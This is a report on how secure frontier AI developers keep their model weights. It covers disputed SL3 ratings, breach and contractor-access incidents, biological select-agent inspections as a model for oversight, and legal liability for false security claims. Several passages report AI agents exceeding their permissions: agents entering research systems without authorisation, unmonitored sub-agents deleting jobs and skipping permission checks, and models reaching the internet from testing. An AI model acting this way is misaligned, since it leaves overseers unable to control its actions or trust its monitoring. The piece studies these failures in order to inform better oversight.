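On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people who knew the results of security reviews told the newspaper that both companies were at SL3 or slightly below it, according to *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

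Rosen wants the companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information, though she accepts this could slow their research. She also thinks the government should share classified threat assessments and its own specialists with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she also saw a mismatch between what they say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. In August, both companies had signed an open letter that called defence against AI-enabled hacking "an immediate leadership priority" (*OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense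 action as AI models improve*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though signing a letter takes little effort.

Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. RAND's role is public only because of that reply, and the reviewers' evidence isn't public. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the story. The ratings therefore rest on two anonymous people and Rosen, who may or may not have taken part in the reviews.

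The ratings were more worrying because the National Security Agency had warned that week, on 2 December, that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some of the cryptography in use today. A foreign government might be able to reproduce those discoveries by stealing the models behind them, and might make the theft one of its few top-priority operations.

### What an assessor can learn from outside

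An assessor without access to a company's systems can still read its policies, study its past breaches, probe its internet-facing network and interview its staff. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies on AI, relied on conversations with insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. It concluded that some of the labs had very weak defences against espionage, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

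These methods are better at ruling a level out than at confirming it. If three engineers separately describe untracked copies of the weights on laptops, the company isn't at SL3, however good its data centre is. But if nobody mentions such copies, the assessor may have talked to the wrong engineers. Outsiders can't count the checkpoints, read the log of exceptions or measure how fast data can leave the main store. They may also miss good controls the company keeps secret, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating.

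Anthropic's objection is therefore fair, but Anthropic can remove it by giving RAND or another security reviewer the same kind of access as METR's team.

Someone deciding whether a training run may start would need more detail than a rating of "at or just below SL3", even if the rating were accurate. One company might fall short because of five exceptions it could close within a month, and another because researchers in several offices keep untracked copies of the weights, which would take much longer to fix.

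### What Anthropic's own report concedes

Four months before the dispute, in mid-August 2026, Anthropic had published its own assessment in its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic states in an appendix that its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but that sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop those attackers yet.

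This admission makes the December dispute smaller than it looks. If Anthropic still defines "sophisticated" insiders as broadly as it did in May 2025, it doesn't claim to stop some of the people an SL3 system has to stop, and RAND could have placed it below SL3 without inspecting its systems. Anthropic also can't easily object to outside assessments in principle, because in its statement about other frontier developers it judged companies whose systems it presumably hasn't inspected.

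Anthropic's earlier commitments went further. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, said that at ASL-3 even states shouldn't be able to steal the weights without significant expense. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates the revision that took sophisticated insiders out of scope to 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

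The August report mostly keeps the scope set in May 2025, but the standard that Anthropic first applied to Opus 4 now has to protect Mythos 5, which only invited organisations may use because it is so good at hacking. A state has much more reason to steal Mythos 5 than it had to steal Opus 4.

Anthropic expects the theft of model weights to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers, some of which have better security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. And as the company checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A reviewer should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights when a developer restricts other ways of gaining access to a model.

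The appendix also lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and a rule that privileged cloud users must log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't reveal which six, so the public can't tell whether any given control has one. The redactions are reasonable because the caveats might help a thief decide where to start. A reviewer with access to the caveats should examine them first.

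Nobody outside the company had to check any of this before publication. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request external review of these reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't used that power for the August report.

### OpenAI's messages and Anthropic's contractors

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, counts the intrusion among the notable lapses at frontier companies. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so on this account the weights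 were safe.

After a hacker broke into OpenAI, executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but decided against a public announcement because the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners. For about 15 months, anyone outside the company who judged its security from public information didn't know about the break-in. OpenAI hadn't yet published a safety framework, so it had made no specific promise about weights or messages that it could have broken.

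A breach can be serious even if the company truthfully says that no weights were taken. Engineers' messages may contain the algorithmic insights that RAND wants developers to protect separately. They may also reveal where the checkpoints are, who can read them and which security rules staff dislike. A reviewer should ask what a thief could have learned from the stolen messages, and whether the company has since changed anything they revealed.

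The incident at Anthropic involved access to a model through its ordinary interface. In spring 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, from general release. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip.

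Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. More than 99% of that access period passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. Response time alone can make a developer's security look better than it was, so reviewers should always ask for the detection time as well.

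According to Anthropic's August report, the contractors didn't access any weights or customer data. That is plausible, because an API key normally gives its holder only the model's answers. But this is the company's own finding, which a reviewer could check by comparing the key's permissions with the weight store's access logs.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents got into some of the company's research systems without permission, so a reviewer should count agents as insiders too.

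### How the gap opens

A company's honest description of its security can be wrong because it leaves something out. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, rated one of the risks from its models as very low. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". About 50,000 contractors rated its models' answers on those platforms, where the filters that block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the transcripts found no worrying misuse, but Anthropic raised its risk rating for February from very low to low.

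A weight-security policy can leave out a whole group of systems in the same way, even though the filters have nothing to do with the weights. To find such a gap, the reviewer can check the policy's scope as they would a certificate's, by asking the developer to mark the systems it covers on a diagram of every system that holds the model's weights or gives out its answers.

Exceptions cause a similar problem inside the systems the policy covers. The August report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which Anthropic wasn't monitoring either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this through the missing jobs. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. ai.rud.is adds that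 Anthropic's automated review of agents' activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

A reviewer can look for unlogged accounts by repeating the dummy-checkpoint test with 20 of the people and programs that can access the cluster. If only 17 appear in the log, the other three have an exemption that somebody should be able to justify.

In the same incident, the agents could skip permission checks because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. Small failures like this accumulate and weaken security over time. Suppose a cluster has 20 important controls, and each has a 2% chance per month of failing without anyone noticing. After a six-month run, any single control has an 89% chance of still working, but the chance that all 20 do is only 9%, assuming they fail independently. The remedy is to repeat the pre-run tests on the current system, since the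 earlier results can't show whether a control has failed since then.

A supplier's mistake can weaken a developer's security without the developer noticing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. It traced this to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. Mowshowitz notes that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment would have revealed the error, whereas a contract requiring isolation would not have. A reviewer should insist on this connection test wherever a supplier will hold checkpoints.

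Changes to the standard itself are easy to miss. Anthropic recorded its May 2025 revision in a public changelog, but someone who had read the policy in April and the Opus 4 announcement in late May could easily have assumed that the rule on insiders hadn't changed. The larger rewrite in February 2026 got far more attention, partly because it broke promises that, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people had relied on when making important decisions. A developer may also change the settings of its internal systems without announcing it.

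The reviewer's check of current settings against the approved ones should catch those. If the reviewer also attaches a dated copy of the policy to the approval, the same check will reveal changes to the standard.

Some statements are stronger than the evidence behind them, such as Microsoft's post about the crash dump or the scores that defence contractors gave themselves. People who overstate their security may believe what they say, so sincerity doesn't show that a claim is true. The reviewer should pick the specific claim that would do the most damage if it were false and ask for the raw records. If a developer says that two people approve every copy of the weights, for example, the reviewer can take the storage system's own list of last month's copies and check for both names beside each one.

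### Why a clean record proves little

No developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading closed model. The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because spies have good reason to keep a theft secret. The theft of Microsoft's key was discovered only because the thieves used it to access a customer's email, but a thief who runs a stolen model on private machines may never do anything a customer could notice.

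Suppose that a company with good security has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a year and a company with bad security has a 40% chance. A reviewer initially thinks a company is equally likely to have good or bad security. If every theft became public, a year with no public theft would raise the chance that the security is good from 50% to 62%. If only one theft in ten became public, it would raise the chance to 51%. These figures are invented, but the true rate of discovery may well be low, given that RAND's experts said few advanced state attacks ever become known.

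Old records also date from when the models were worth less. A company that suffered no theft in 2024 may have had nothing that a state would spend $10 million to steal.

Known incidents can mislead in the opposite direction, because the public hears most about the companies that look for problems and admit them. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported. It made an embarrassing headline. But the effort was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. A company without such a programme would have avoided the headline and kept the flaw. (A way into OpenAI's systems isn't necessarily a way to the weights, which should be behind several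 more layers of defence.)

Anthropic had a similar experience after it disclosed the three testing incidents in July. Members of Congress wrote to its chief executive to ask for the logs and raise the possibility of negligence (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The questions were reasonable, but a rival that had found the same thing and said nothing would have received no letter, and other companies will have noticed that. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, thought better of Anthropic after reading the August one because it revealed a lot that the company didn't have to reveal. He said this held only if Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

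Ranking developers' security by the number of incidents they publish can put them in the wrong order. If one developer has five incidents and publishes all five, and another has 20 and publishes two, the first looks more than twice as bad even though the second has had four times as many. A reviewer with the power to demand records can ask both developers for every incident in the past two years, under one definition that includes near misses.

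It is then more useful to compare how each incident was discovered, and Anthropic's disclosures are worrying on this point. An outsider's tip revealed the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, missing jobs revealed the unmonitored agents, and problems at another company led to the discovery that models in testing could reach the internet. Anthropic's own monitoring did not flag any of the three. It may have caught many other problems before they became incidents worth reporting, and a reviewer should ask to see those too.

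## Select agent inspections of biological laboratories

Anthropic could have kept quiet about most of its 2026 incidents, but a US laboratory that works with anthrax bacteria must tell the government immediately if it can't account for a vial, even if the vial turns up the next day. The laboratory also needs the government's approval before it can have the bacteria. For more than 20 years, the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs this system, has checked laboratories' security before the dangerous material arrives.

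"Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the rules for them developed. Congress first acted in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, but the rules that followed covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended them to possession and use. Two agencies administer the rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to human health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, handles threats to animals and plants. Both cover anthrax because it threatens people and animals.

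### Approval before possession

The regulations in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* prohibit anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration. Diagnostic laboratories that find one in a patient's sample are exempt if they report it and promptly destroy or transfer it. The agriculture rules have the same structure.

To apply for a certificate, a laboratory tells the government which agents it wants, who will have access to them, and what work those people will do in which rooms. The certificate covers one location and only the agents and activities listed on it. It lasts at most three years, and the laboratory needs approval before changing anything on it. The laboratory must meet the rules for every agent on its certificate, including agents it hasn't received yet.

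Each laboratory names a Responsible Official, who must have the authority to enforce the rules and be physically present at the site. To keep working with select agents after that person leaves, the laboratory must appoint another government-approved official.

The laboratory also writes a security plan based on the risks at its site. The plan covers locks, inventories, computer systems, suspicious visitors and lost keys, among other things. Cleaners and repair staff without approval need a constant escort wherever they might reach an agent. The laboratory may replace some standard measures with others at least as secure. It must review the plan every year and test it with an exercise. It must also recount the affected agents whenever a collection moves or a lead scientist arrives or leaves.

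Everyone who will have access to select agents goes through an FBI check, which *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes. The Responsible Official requests access for the person, who fills in a form and gives two sets of fingerprints for an FBI unit to review. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars the person from access, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years.

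According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 8,902 people had approval for access to select agents at the end of that year. The programme granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals during the year and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four people appealed and lost.

A records check misses any wrongdoing that nobody has recorded. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who secretly ran a Chinese company while copying files, would probably have passed one unless an intelligence agency already suspected him.

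### Extra rules for the most dangerous agents

The government puts the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties in Tier 1, including Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered laboratories had approval for at least one Tier 1 agent. Smallpox is also in Tier 1 but has its own, stricter rules.

| | All select agents | Tier 1 | Smallpox |
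|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have access | People with government approval after an FBI check | Also assessed by the laboratory, before access and continuously afterwards | Also a Top Secret clearance for anyone working without an escort |
| Barriers | Locked containers in an area separate from public spaces | At least three barriers, plus intrusion alarms | At least four, including a perimeter fence |
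| Response to an intruder | A written plan, tested every year | Guards or police within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold the intruder until they arrive | Trained guards on site at all times |

The laboratory's own assessment partly makes up for the limits of the FBI check. Staff with access to Tier 1 agents must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could make their access unsafe. They also get an annual briefing on recognising insider threats.

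### From inspection to suspension

The programme inspects every laboratory before granting its first certificate and again before each renewal. Its policy is to visit at least once more between renewals, and in February 2017 it decided to make all these visits unannounced. It aims to inspect laboratories at the highest level of biological containment every year. GAO reports that one or two inspectors can cover a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

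Inspectors walk through the rooms, interview staff, read the records and work through checklists. Items in an older checklist, *Inspection Checklist for ABSL-2 Laboratories*, cite the section of the regulations or the safety manual they come from, so a laboratory can see what it has to do and why.

The inspectors then grade each violation they find. A low-severity finding is unlikely to be an immediate threat to health, a moderate one could become a threat, and a serious one is an immediate threat or shows a need for systemic improvement. The Federal Select Agent Program (2023) counted 2,676 findings from 2019 to 2022, of which 75% were low, 20% moderate and 5% serious. Inspections averaged three to four findings in most years, so there was roughly one serious finding for every five or six inspections.

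The Federal Select Agent Program aims to tell a laboratory within ten business days about any finding that requires immediate action, and to issue the final report within 30. In 2025, it issued 164 final reports and made two findings that required immediate action. It met the 30-day target for 88% of the reports, down from 100% in each of the three previous years. The federal government shutdown in the autumn caused almost all the delays.

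A laboratory with serious or repeated problems can agree to a corrective action plan, with deadlines that the programme monitors. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. When the government suspends a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents and secure them. The programme can also refer a case to investigators who can impose fines. In 2017, the maximum fine per violation was $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a laboratory. The programme tells the FBI about possible crimes.

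The programme rarely uses the strongest of these powers. In 2024, it carried out 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations. One laboratory started a corrective action plan, and the programme referred one for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It notified the FBI of 14 matters, including nine losses of agents. One laboratory found the missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as someone using up a sample without updating the inventory.

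There were also 273 reports of releases, which include needlestick injuries and spills outside the protective equipment, but nobody became ill. Only 83 of the reports came from registered laboratories. Most of the others came from laboratories that test samples without knowing in advance what is in them.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015, the Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax bacteria by mistake. According to GAO, the shipments had gone on for 12 years and reached nearly 200 laboratories around the world. Dugway's staff thought they had killed the bacteria before sending them. Some had survived, but no one was infected.

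A laboratory on the usual three-year cycle would have gone through about four renewals in that time. Inspectors could see the locks, the inventory and the written procedures, but they could not have learned from these whether the method for killing the bacteria worked. The programme told GAO that the laboratory was responsible for checking this. Some experts told GAO that too little emphasis on verifying such methods may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015.

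The rules also don't apply to dead bacteria. Once Dugway's staff decided a batch was dead, they could ship it without the approval that live anthrax needs. Because they wrongly assumed the bacteria were dead, neither the laboratory's precautions nor the government's kept live anthrax from being shipped.

Dugway wasn't the only laboratory with this problem. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times laboratories had failed to kill pathogens properly between 2003 and 2015. Since the government changed the rules in 2017, a laboratory has had to test its method, keep the data and review the method every year. The lead scientist signs a certificate for the treated material, and a copy must accompany any shipment. The certificate is still the laboratory's own statement, but inspectors can ask for the data behind it.

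An inspector who checks the rooms on a certificate has little chance of finding agents stored elsewhere. In July 2014, for example, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox on its campus, in a storage room of a laboratory that belonged to the Food and Drug Administration. Smallpox has the strictest rules in the programme, but these vials had apparently been kept without any of the protection those rules require. In January 2024, the agencies proposed requiring people to report such discoveries (Federal Register (2024)).

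### The suspension at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, works on Ebola and other deadly diseases. Army Times (2019) reported that CDC inspectors found violations there in June 2019 and that the CDC suspended the institute's registration until it corrected them. The suspension halted all of the institute's work with select agents.

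According to ClearanceJobs (2019), the main reasons were that staff hadn't followed local procedures, some hadn't had their periodic recertification training, and the system for decontaminating laboratory wastewater had failed. The U.S. Army traced many of the problems to the breakdown of a steam sterilisation plant, which had forced the institute to treat its wastewater with chemicals instead. The Army said no infectious material had been found outside the containment areas.

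Released CDC correspondence shows that another inspection was scheduled for 18 to 29 March 2019, before the one in June. The CDC at first declined to explain the suspension, citing national security, but ABC7 later obtained documents that described violations, some of them serious, from a series of inspections that year. If the March visit went ahead as planned, either the inspectors missed some of the problems or the institute hadn't fixed them by June. A laboratory can keep working for months after a two-week inspection with faults that later justify closing it.

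The CDC partly lifted the suspension in November 2019 and restored the full registration on 27 March 2020, after another visit. By then the institute had been wholly or partly closed for about eight months. The government had stopped work at an important military laboratory over weak procedures and missed training, before any pathogen had escaped.

### What GAO criticised

In a 2017 report, GAO found that the programme had shortcomings in meeting each of five requirements for effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce the rules.

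**Independence.** The CDC and APHIS both have laboratories that must be registered. The two agencies had agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories and that, from March 2015, the CDC would lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year, and its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

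The programme also rarely penalised federal laboratories. From 2003 to 2016, it suspended or revoked the registrations of ten laboratories, only one of them federal, and no federal laboratory had ever paid a fine. The programme had referred various laboratories to investigators for failing to kill pathogens properly, but it did not refer those of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, after two incidents in 2014.

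Experts and laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent too much time counting vials and reading inventory records. A thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. Some inspectors checked that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. The programme hadn't formally assessed which activities were most dangerous, so it couldn't tell whether inspectors were using their time well. An APHIS official explained the emphasis on security by saying that inspectors can easily check that a door has a lock, but it is harder to measure whether people work safely.

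**Staffing.** The CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. Inspectors often spent a third to a half of their time travelling, or more. In 2016, the CDC took up to 224 business days to issue a report, and 27% of its reports missed the 30-day target. At one point, APHIS had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems. One laboratory lost a research grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

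Inspectors also disagreed about the rules, and some treated what they considered good practice as compulsory. An earlier internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, had called for clear categories of severity, which the three-level scale now provides.

GAO has since marked all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. Since December 2017, written procedures have required APHIS to lead inspections of CDC laboratories and the CDC to lead inspections of APHIS laboratories, and managers check this before and after each visit. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations about independence. The programme now uses risk scores to schedule inspections and trains the two agencies' inspectors together.

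Some of the original criticism still applies. The programme remains part of two agencies that run laboratories, whereas Great Britain gives the job to an independent health and safety agency. The risk scores are based on a laboratory's size, its agents and its past violations, so they are more useful for choosing which laboratory to visit next than for deciding what to examine there, which was the subject of the complaint about vials.

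It is hard to say how much the inspections have achieved, partly because there is no group of similar, uninspected laboratories for comparison. The programme says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and no illnesses have been reported among the public. Nobody has reported a theft either, but the inventory system might not reveal one. There is better evidence on a smaller scale from the inspections that laboratories must carry out on themselves every year. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* found that 18 of 21 laboratories said they had done these properly from 2013 to 2015, and that the CDC had already identified nearly all of the others.

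### What a reviewer of AI developers could copy

The programme's rules and GAO's reports on them concern germs, so applying them to model weights is an inference, though several rules would need little change.

The most important lesson from select agent inspections is that a laboratory must have its security in place before it receives any agents. A certificate for a training run could name the data centre, the storage systems, the people with access and the permitted activities. Engineers would then need approval before copying checkpoints to an ordinary server for debugging, and copying them without approval would be a violation even if nobody stole them.

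The regulations' definition of access is also worth copying. It covers anyone who possesses an agent or has "the ability to gain possession" of it. Applied to model weights, it would include an administrator who has never opened a checkpoint but could grant himself permission. A developer that lists only the researchers who use the weights would have to add the people who run the storage, backups and login system.

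Approval of named people would carry over too, though the FBI's check is too shallow for a job that a foreign intelligence service might want to place someone in. Tier 1's combination of a government check and continuous assessment by the employer is a better model, because the government can search records that a company can't see and the company can notice when someone starts behaving strangely.

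The power to suspend gives inspectors' findings consequences. The CDC could order Fort Detrick to stop work, whereas a private auditor can report that a developer is copying checkpoints to an insecure server, but the developer decides what to do about it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives examples of violations at each level of severity, with the penalties that might follow. A developer with a similar list would know before a training run which security failures could stop it.

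AI developers could make a mistake similar to Dugway's. A developer may relax its protection of a checkpoint because it believes the checkpoint has been deleted or the model is too weak to be dangerous. Either belief can be wrong, and a reviewer who inspects only the protected systems won't find out. The reviewer should ask for evidence every time a copy leaves those systems, such as proof that the developer destroyed the encryption key or test results for the version it now considers harmless.

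Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. In fiscal year 2016, the two agencies spent about $26.5 million overseeing 276 laboratories, or roughly $96,000 per laboratory. Inspecting an AI developer would cost far more than inspecting a typical laboratory, because the work requires rarer skills and the attackers are more capable. But there are far fewer developers to inspect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

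The programme works from a list. Scientists know what a listed agent such as anthrax does, and a vial of it will be about as dangerous next year as it is today. The agencies must review the list at least every two years, and in January 2025 they removed the three species of *Brucella* bacteria that had been the agents most often registered with the CDC. Nobody could put a model on such a list before training, because its abilities can only be forecast at that stage.

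A list can also be too narrow. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the programme for covering only whole genomes and not shorter dangerous sequences. A rule that covered only complete weight files would leave a similar gap, since a thief may need only a tenth of the data.

A less familiar part of the regulations, which is closer to a review before training, requires advance approval for some experiments because of what they could create, such as a pathogen that resists the drugs used to treat it. The laboratory has to describe the experiment and the science behind it, and also needs permission to possess the products. An AI rule could likewise depend on what the developer knows beforehand, such as how much computing power it will use and which abilities it is trying to produce. But the regulations define only three narrow types of restricted experiment, and in 2024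 the programme received only two requests, both of which it approved. An AI regulator would have far less experience to draw on in predicting what a large training run might produce.

The programme's physical security measures are also less useful for weights. Guards who arrive within 15 minutes can catch a burglar with a vial, but a connection of one gigabyte per second can transfer 900 gigabytes in that time, nearly half of a two-terabyte model. The rule is meant to delay a thief until someone can respond. That aim also applies to weights, where a limit on outgoing data provides the delay.

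GAO's experts criticised the counting of vials because pathogens can multiply. In this respect pathogens are somewhat like model weights, which can be copied. But a thief has to keep a pathogen alive and know how to grow it, whereas a copy of the weights is perfect and doesn't decay.

A suspended laboratory stops producing dangerous material and keeps its existing stock in a locked freezer, but a developer that stops a training run still has a checkpoint that thieves may want. The order to stop should therefore specify what happens to existing copies. The select agent rules do this by requiring a suspended laboratory to secure its agents and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them.

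The programme is also slow by the standards of AI. Of the 15 applications for new registrations it reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one it approved dated from 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, for example if their buildings weren't ready. But even a one-year wait would be too long for a developer that releases several major models a year. The programme also approved 960 changes to existing registrations that needed its review, about four per laboratory. A developer that adds servers and staff every week would need many more approvals, so a regulator would have to approve routine changes under general conditions and individually review only changes that put the weights somewhere new.

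Even with those conditions, the inspectors would need a standard to inspect against. The select agent programme has an established federal manual of laboratory safety and can draw on people with doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine, yet its inspectors still interpreted the rules differently. The SL5 standard for AI is still an early draft, and qualified assessors are scarce. Early inspections of AI developers would probably be inconsistent, and their results would deserve less trust than those of CDC inspections.

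## Legal liability for misstating security

Between inspections, a reviewer has to rely on what the developer says about its security. Liability for false statements makes a signed statement better evidence, because signing becomes riskier for a developer with poor security. But US law has no general rule against lying about security. The legal risk depends on who heard the statement and what they did because of it.

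### Four laws and what each requires

Suppose a developer says that only 43 accounts can read its checkpoints, when the real number is 400.

If the developer said this to win or keep a federal contract, the False Claims Act may apply. The government must prove that the statement was false, that the developer knew it was false, and that it was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. A developer also counts as knowing if it deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly ignored the signs. Materiality can be the hardest to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying in full after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. An agency that learns about the 400 accounts and keeps paying in full therefore weakens its own case.

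A developer that loses such a case owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private citizen who knows of the fraud can start a case by filing a sealed complaint on the government's behalf, and receives 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm.

If the developer made the statement to investors, it may have committed securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show that a reasonable investor would have considered the number of accounts important and, for the main fraud rule, that the company misled people intentionally or recklessly. Investors who sue must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company doesn't break the main rule merely by staying silent, but it can break the rule by telling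 a half-truth.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims to customers that are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. But few people consider who can read the next model's checkpoints when they choose a chatbot, and for a first offence the FTC can usually only order the company to stop making the claim.

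State AI laws are newer and aim more directly at what developers say about severe risks.

| Law | Who was misled | What the developer must have known | Who can sue | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | The federal government, over money | That the claim was false, or it recklessly didn't check | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | Three times the loss, plus penalties |
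| Securities fraud | Investors | Usually the same | The SEC or investors | Fines or damages |
| FTC Act | Customers | Nothing | The FTC | An order, with fines for breaking it |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, about catastrophic risk | Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

A lie told only to a private auditor may fall outside the first three, unless the auditor passes it on to an agency or to investors. The contract for the review should therefore set its own penalty for lying. If the reviewer is a federal agency, lying to it about something material is normally a crime, even when no payment depends on the answer.

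### Three organisations that settled

In 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a security score of 104 out of 110 on the scale that CMMC later built on. An auditor it hired the following year scored it at minus 142 and found that it was failing 78% of the requirements, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. MORSECORP didn't send the government a corrected score for nearly a year, and by then investigators had subpoenaed it.

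MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, had already sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023 (Foley & Lardner, 2025). He alleged that senior executives knew about the failures and that false claims had won the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000.

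Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its score. A company can face legal action over a score it believed was correct when it submitted it, if it later learns the score is wrong and doesn't update it.

In July 2022, two of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity officials also sued their employer, claiming that it had made up the scores it submitted for its federal research (Report on Research Compliance, *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ*, 2025). The government alleged that one laboratory had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools while it did sensitive cyber-defence research for the military (Bloomberg Government, *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement*, 2025). The university's research arm agreed to pay $875,000 to settle the case. Georgia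 Tech denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act lawsuit. The case concerned machines with vulnerable software that the company sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The lawsuit also alleged that Illumina had falsely said the software met ISO and NIST standards. TechNadu reported that the whistleblower, a former director at the company, will receive $1.9 million. Illumina disputed the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

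None of these settlements depended on proof that anyone had stolen data. This matters for model weights because a theft may go unnoticed. In each case the government learned of the problem from someone inside the organisation.

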